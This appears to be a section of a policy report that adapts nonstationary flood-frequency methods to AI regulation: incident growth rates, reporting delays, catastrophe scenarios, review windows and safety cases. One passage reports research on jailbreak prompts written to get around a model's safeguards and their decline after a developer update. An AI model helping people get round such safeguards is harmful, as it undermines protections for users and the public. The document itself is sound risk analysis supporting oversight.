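In *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017) fitted models to the first half of each of 1,250 American river records and compared the forecasts with the floods in the second half. Models that assumed constant risk gave better forecasts overall. Extending the trend rarely helped, even when the trend continued.

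In river basins that people had physically altered, a third method, which Luke and colleagues call an updated stationary model, did much better than both. It uses the trend only to estimate the risk at the end of the first half of the record, then holds the risk at that level.

A regulator could use the same method for an AI system, but it would underestimate a hazard that doubles every year. Suppose the regulator has data from the first two years of the running example and wants to forecast the total hazard over the other three. Assuming that the average of the first two years will continue gives 4.5 times the first year's hazard, and assuming that the second year's level will continue gives 6 times. The true figure is 28 times. The second assumption is more accurate over a shorter period, giving half of the true hazard for the third year alone.

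*Return Levels under Nonstationarity* (2019) describes a test of whether assuming constant risk and modelling a trend give significantly different estimates. In one application, the 100-year flood was 32% smaller under constant risk than under the expected waiting time method, and 29% smaller than under a method based on the expected number of events. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trend models' uncertainty ranges were at least twice as wide. But this doesn't rule out a real difference. If the trend was real, an engineer who assumed constant risk would have prepared for a flood about 30% too small.

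The best method also depends on the data. *Simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments based on observed annual peak flows* (Hecht, Barth and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods on artificial flood records. Trend models were less suitable for records with a few very large floods and growing variability. AI losses probably have both features, since most incidents are small, a few are very costly, and the technology keeps changing.

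*Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, recommends trend models mainly where change has plausible and predictable causes. It also describes the assumption of constant risk as no longer tenable for long-lived structures. The US Geological Survey's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* says that US federal guidance on flood estimates does not explain how to account for trends, and warns that ignoring them can waste money or endanger the public.

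### Which premises hold for AI

| Premise | Rivers | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The record is long enough to establish a trend | Often not, even with decades of data | No, there are only a few years of comparable counts |
| Growth is large compared with chance variation | Usually not | Probably, for common incidents |
| Somebody measures the causes of growth | Sometimes | Yes, for use and compute |
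| Analysts know how the causes affect harm | Partly | No |
| People can revise the decision quickly | Rarely | Usually, unless the developer has published the weights |

The case for assuming constant risk is strongest when growth is slow. In Rootzén and Katz's example of a dike, ignoring the trend raised the 50-year flood risk from 5% to about 6.5%, and uncertainty about the trend could easily outweigh such a small correction. In the running example, ignoring growth raises the lifetime risk from 1% to 6.0%. An analyst who put the growth factor anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 would forecast a lifetime risk between 2.6% and 12%. That range is wide, but both ends are proportionally closer to the true 6.0% than the 1% forecast that assumes no growth.

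An AI developer can also meet part of Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's test. It knows how many customers it has and when it plans to release a stronger model, so it can forecast use for at least a few months. It has no similar basis for forecasting how the new model will change the probability of severe harm per use. A reasonable compromise is to model the growth in use and treat the probability per use as uncertain.

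Milly and colleagues had better reasons to expect a particular kind of change, because thermodynamics links a warmer atmosphere to changes in rain and snow. No comparable theory links growth in AI use and compute to harm, since safeguards may offset some or all of that growth's effect.

The link between capability and harm may also change suddenly. A model that fails at one step of a dangerous task may be of little use to an attacker, while its successor can complete the whole task. Suppose a system's hazard is constant, except that each year after the first brings a 10% chance of a single, lasting tenfold jump. The expected five-year hazard is then 13 times the first year's, compared with 5 times if no jump were possible. There is a 66% chance that no jump happens in those five years, in which case the record would look stationary.

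According to Slater and colleagues, a sudden change in a river, caused by a new reservoir for example, may be easier to trace to its cause than a gradual change. Similarly, AI regulators can find out when a developer releases a new model or gives an agent new tools, so they would know when to look for a jump in risk, but not how large it might be.

### How fast recorded incidents are growing

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count grew by a factor of 1.56 in the first year and 1.55 in the second. With counts of this size, chance alone would typically make the two ratios differ by more than a tenth, so their close agreement is partly luck and is weaker evidence of a steady trend than it appears.

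If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the latest ratio is:

(362 / 233) × exp(±1.96 × √(1/362 + 1/233)), or about 1.32 to 1.83

If the hazard grew at the same rate as the incident count, its five-year total would be 9 to 24 times the first year's hazard, compared with 5 times if risk were constant. In the running example, the lifetime risk would be 1.9% to 4.6%, well above the 1% target.

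The true interval is probably wider, because one defect can cause many incidents. If incidents came in bursts of five, the interval for the growth factor would be about 1.08 to 2.24, and the total hazard over five years would be between 6 and 45 times the first year's. The calculation also assumes that the escalation share stays constant. The index covers AI in general, but a threshold may apply to one developer whose systems are growing much faster or slower.

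Changes in reporting matter as much as chance. Williams and Scurrell consider the counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires them to report only serious cases. If the same fraction of incidents went unreported every year, the growth factor would still be correct. But if the reported share rose from 20% to 25% between 2024 and 2025, the true growth factor would be 1.24 instead of 1.55, and the five-year hazard would be 8 times the first year's. If the share fell from 25% to 20%, the true factor would be 1.94, and the five-year hazard would be 28 times the first year's.

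Late reports can also distort the trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that average, a count taken on 31 December misses about 40% of the year's incidents. An analyst who compared that count with the previous year's complete one would underestimate growth, or might see a decline where there was none.

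Abraham and colleagues borrow methods from epidemiologists, who also have to act on incomplete and late reports. They correct the counts for delays, use and media attention, and then assign each kind of harm to one of six phases:

1. No recorded incidents.
2. Rare incidents.
3. Rapid expansion, with incidents growing faster than use.
4. A persistently high rate that safeguards have not reduced.
5. A persistent but lower rate, with less severe harm, because safeguards are working.
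6. Rare incidents, with effective safeguards.

A regulator could use the phases to choose a risk model. Constant risk per use is a reasonable assumption when a harm has a stable rate, but not during rapid expansion. Even at a stable rate, total harm grows if use grows.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should make the final decision about which phase a harm is in, with statistical models as an aid. They based this on a comparison of counts from news reports about self-driving vehicles with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them. They also describe how to estimate the chance that a harm will move from one phase to another. In their hypothetical example, a rare harm has a 30% chance of entering rapid expansion during the forecast period. Such an estimate could help a regulator allow for a jump that has not yet happened.

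### Projections to 2030

The growth rate is different in the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers hazards as well as incidents. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that the monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. The monthly count therefore grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

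They then projected three scenarios for 2030. The count exceeds 2,500 a month in the worst case and reaches about 1,000 in the average case. In the best case, strong regulation makes it decline after 2025, possibly to below its level at the time of the study.

In the worst case, the figure grows from 500 a month in late 2023 to 2,500 in 2030. That is a growth factor of only about 1.3 a year, lower than either database has recorded, so a regulator should not use the worst case as an upper limit. The best case is also a poor basis for a threshold, because it assumes successful regulation, which the threshold is meant to provide.

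A single decision by a developer can also break a trend. Cebrian and colleagues examined more than 1,400 "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. The number of such prompts was growing until OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023 and made them harder to use, after which it fell. A growth curve fitted in May would have been far too high by the end of the year, although nobody knows exactly how many prompts there would have been without the update.

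Regulators can also influence the counts. Cebrian and colleagues simulated an authority that receives more reports than it can investigate. Investigating the highest-priority reports first did more to reduce severe risks, but it could neglect ordinary users' reports and discourage those users from reporting more. The number of recorded incidents might then fall even while actual incidents kept rising.

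### Why uncertain growth raises the estimate

When the growth factor is unknown, using the average of its plausible values underestimates the risk. Suppose growth factors of 1 and 3 are equally likely, so the average is 2. Over five years, the total hazard is 5 times the first year's hazard with a factor of 1 and 121 times with a factor of 3. These totals average 63, about twice the total of 31 for a factor of 2.

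Because growth compounds, hazard rises much more when growth is faster than expected than it falls when growth is slower. This asymmetry depends strongly on the length of the forecast.

| Years | Total if the factor is 2 | Average total if the factor is 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 22 |
| 5 | 31 | 63 |

In the running example, the expected lifetime risk rises from 6.0% to about 11%. To bring it back to 1%, the regulator would have to lower the permitted first-year hazard from 0.032% to about 0.016%.

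Even then, the system would meet the target only on average. With a first-year hazard of 0.016%, the lifetime risk is 0.08% if the hazard stays constant and 1.9% if it triples every year. To meet the target in both cases, the regulator can allow at most 0.0083% in the first year. The choice between the two limits depends on whether the 1% target already includes uncertainty about growth, so the regulator should settle this when it sets the target.

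This example also shows a weakness in the advice to keep a constant-risk model and widen its range. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis had in mind changes that could occur in either direction without changing the average. Here the average hazard rises from 1 in the first year to 41 in the fifth, even though nobody can predict which growth factor is correct. A wider range around a constant average would leave out most of the danger.

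The size of the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty. For the Stanford counts, chance variation in the growth factor raises the expected five-year total only from about 14.5 times the first year's total to about 15 times. Doubt about whether the recorded trend applies to catastrophes at all has a much larger effect.

Incident counts can quickly remove some of the doubt about the growth factor. If a system had 20 common incidents in its first year, it would have about 20 in its second with a growth factor of 1 and about 60 with a factor of 3, a difference that is easy to detect. The regulator could then relax or tighten the later thresholds. This works only if common incidents and catastrophes grow at the same rate.

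### Estimating risk from scenarios

There are no past catastrophes from which to estimate how catastrophic risk grows, but insurers have some experience assessing events that have never happened. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

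*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new scenarios. Over time, fewer possible events remain unimagined.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems sensible, since people who have spent weeks on a story may overestimate how likely it is. They also argue that detail can reduce exaggerated fears. A vague warning about an AI-designed weapon is hard to assess, but a full scenario shows which materials an attacker would need and where someone might intervene.

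For yearly thresholds, the underwriters would have to give a probability for each year instead of one overall figure. The table shows how this might work, with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Hazard in year 1 | Hazard in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent disrupts a national payment system | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| A beginner makes a dangerous pathogen | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Attackers shut down a power grid | 0.03% | 0.10% |
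| Total | 0.06% | 0.40% |

The total hazard grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. If growth is steady, the five-year hazard is 0.96%, slightly under the 1% target. However, the table covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. If the others add a tenth as much hazard, the system exceeds the target. The total also counts some events twice if the scenarios overlap.

When underwriters disagree about growth, the regulator should average their five-year totals rather than their growth factors. If two underwriters chose yearly growth factors of 1 and 3, their totals would average 63 times the first year's risk. Averaging the factors first would give 31 times, about half as much.

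The main weakness of the method is that underwriters have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else. Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that scenarios can improve on estimates from history alone, but only if the underwriters' estimates contain real information. They acknowledge that deep ambiguity would remain.

Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. Slater and colleagues describe stress tests, in which engineers look for the conditions under which a design would fail. An AI regulator could similarly look for the growth factor at which a system would exceed its lifetime target. With a first-year hazard of 0.05%, the running example stays within its target as long as the growth factor is below about 1.7. The regulator would then only have to judge whether growth is likely to stay below that level, which is easier than forecasting an exact figure. The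 Stanford counts do not rule out faster growth, since their interval extends to 1.83.

### Constant risk within a short window

A review window is how long a threshold and its risk estimate hold before both must be renewed. If the window is short enough, the regulator can treat the risk as constant within it. This resembles the updated stationary model that did well in altered river basins, except that the regulator keeps updating the estimate.

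The error depends on how much the hazard grows before the next review. Let g be the yearly growth factor and w the length of the window in years. If growth is smooth, the hazard during the window exceeds an estimate based on the starting rate by a factor of:

(g^w − 1) / (w × ln g)

| Yearly growth factor | One-year window | Three-month window | One-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
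| 2 | 1.44 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1.09 |

If the hazard doubles every year, a yearly review underestimates it by a factor of 1.44, and a quarterly review by a factor of 1.09. Even if the hazard grows eightfold a year, the quarterly error is a factor of 1.3. A regulator could therefore protect against any smooth growth up to eightfold a year by setting each quarterly limit about 25% below the risk it could accept. It would need an upper bound on the growth rate, but not a forecast.

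This assumes that the estimate is up to date when the window begins. If the hazard doubles every year and the data are 170 days old, as the average report on self-driving vehicles is, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.38 at the start. Growth during a quarterly window raises the error to a factor of 1.5. That is larger than the error from a yearly review with current data, so reducing delays may help more than reviewing more often.

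Sudden jumps in the hazard also make the estimate too low. If the hazard rises tenfold one month into a quarter, the quarter's total is seven times the estimate. Regulators could reduce this error by ending the window early whenever a developer releases a stronger model, gives an agent new powers or gains many more users than expected. They would still miss a jump with another cause, such as a criminal discovering a new way to misuse an old model.

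*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and in the paper it covers only a limited deployment window. When the window ends, the developer has to justify the system's continued use.

More recent proposals also include monitoring between reviews. Williams and Scurrell propose that developers keep reducing harm after release while outside evaluators test the systems and monitor their use. Many organisations are far from ready for this. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents actively monitored the AI systems they were using, and a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Without monitoring data, a developer would have little new evidence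 to offer at each review and might resubmit the old safety case.

### What short windows cannot promise

A regulator that approves a system one quarter at a time can limit its lifetime risk only by also keeping a running total and refusing renewal when the next quarter would exceed the remaining allowance. Suppose the regulator does this in the running example, with smooth growth and no new safeguards, and estimates each quarter's hazard from the rate at the start of that quarter. The system passes its reviews for two and a half years and then has to stop. Its cumulative risk by then is about 0.94%, within the permitted 1%, so the regulator has met the lifetime target without forecasting growth.

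With yearly reviews, the same method fails. At the end of the second year, the regulator estimates that the system's lifetime risk so far is 0.42% and that the third year will add 0.56%, so it approves the third year. The true figures are 0.60% and 0.80%, so the lifetime risk reaches 1.4% before the next review.

Even the quarterly reviews succeed only because the system stops halfway through its intended life. A regulator who relies on short windows can promise either to stay within 1% or to allow five years of service, but not both. Promising both requires a forecast of how fast the hazard will grow and how quickly safeguards will improve. Customers who plan to build a hospital's records or a payment system around the product will want to know about this limitation before they start.

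Users' dependence on the system also makes the limit on risk less credible. If use grows by half each year, the system has almost three times as many users after two and a half years as at the start, and some of them may be unable to work without it. The regulator would be under strong pressure to let it run for another quarter, and then another. Agreeing before launch on how to withdraw the system or reduce its service would make a refusal more believable.

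Short windows don't help with irreversible decisions. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can review the risk every month but can't withdraw the copies. So before publication, the regulator has to estimate how much the risk will grow, even if the forecast is uncertain, because assuming constant risk would mean assuming that people will never find new uses for the model.
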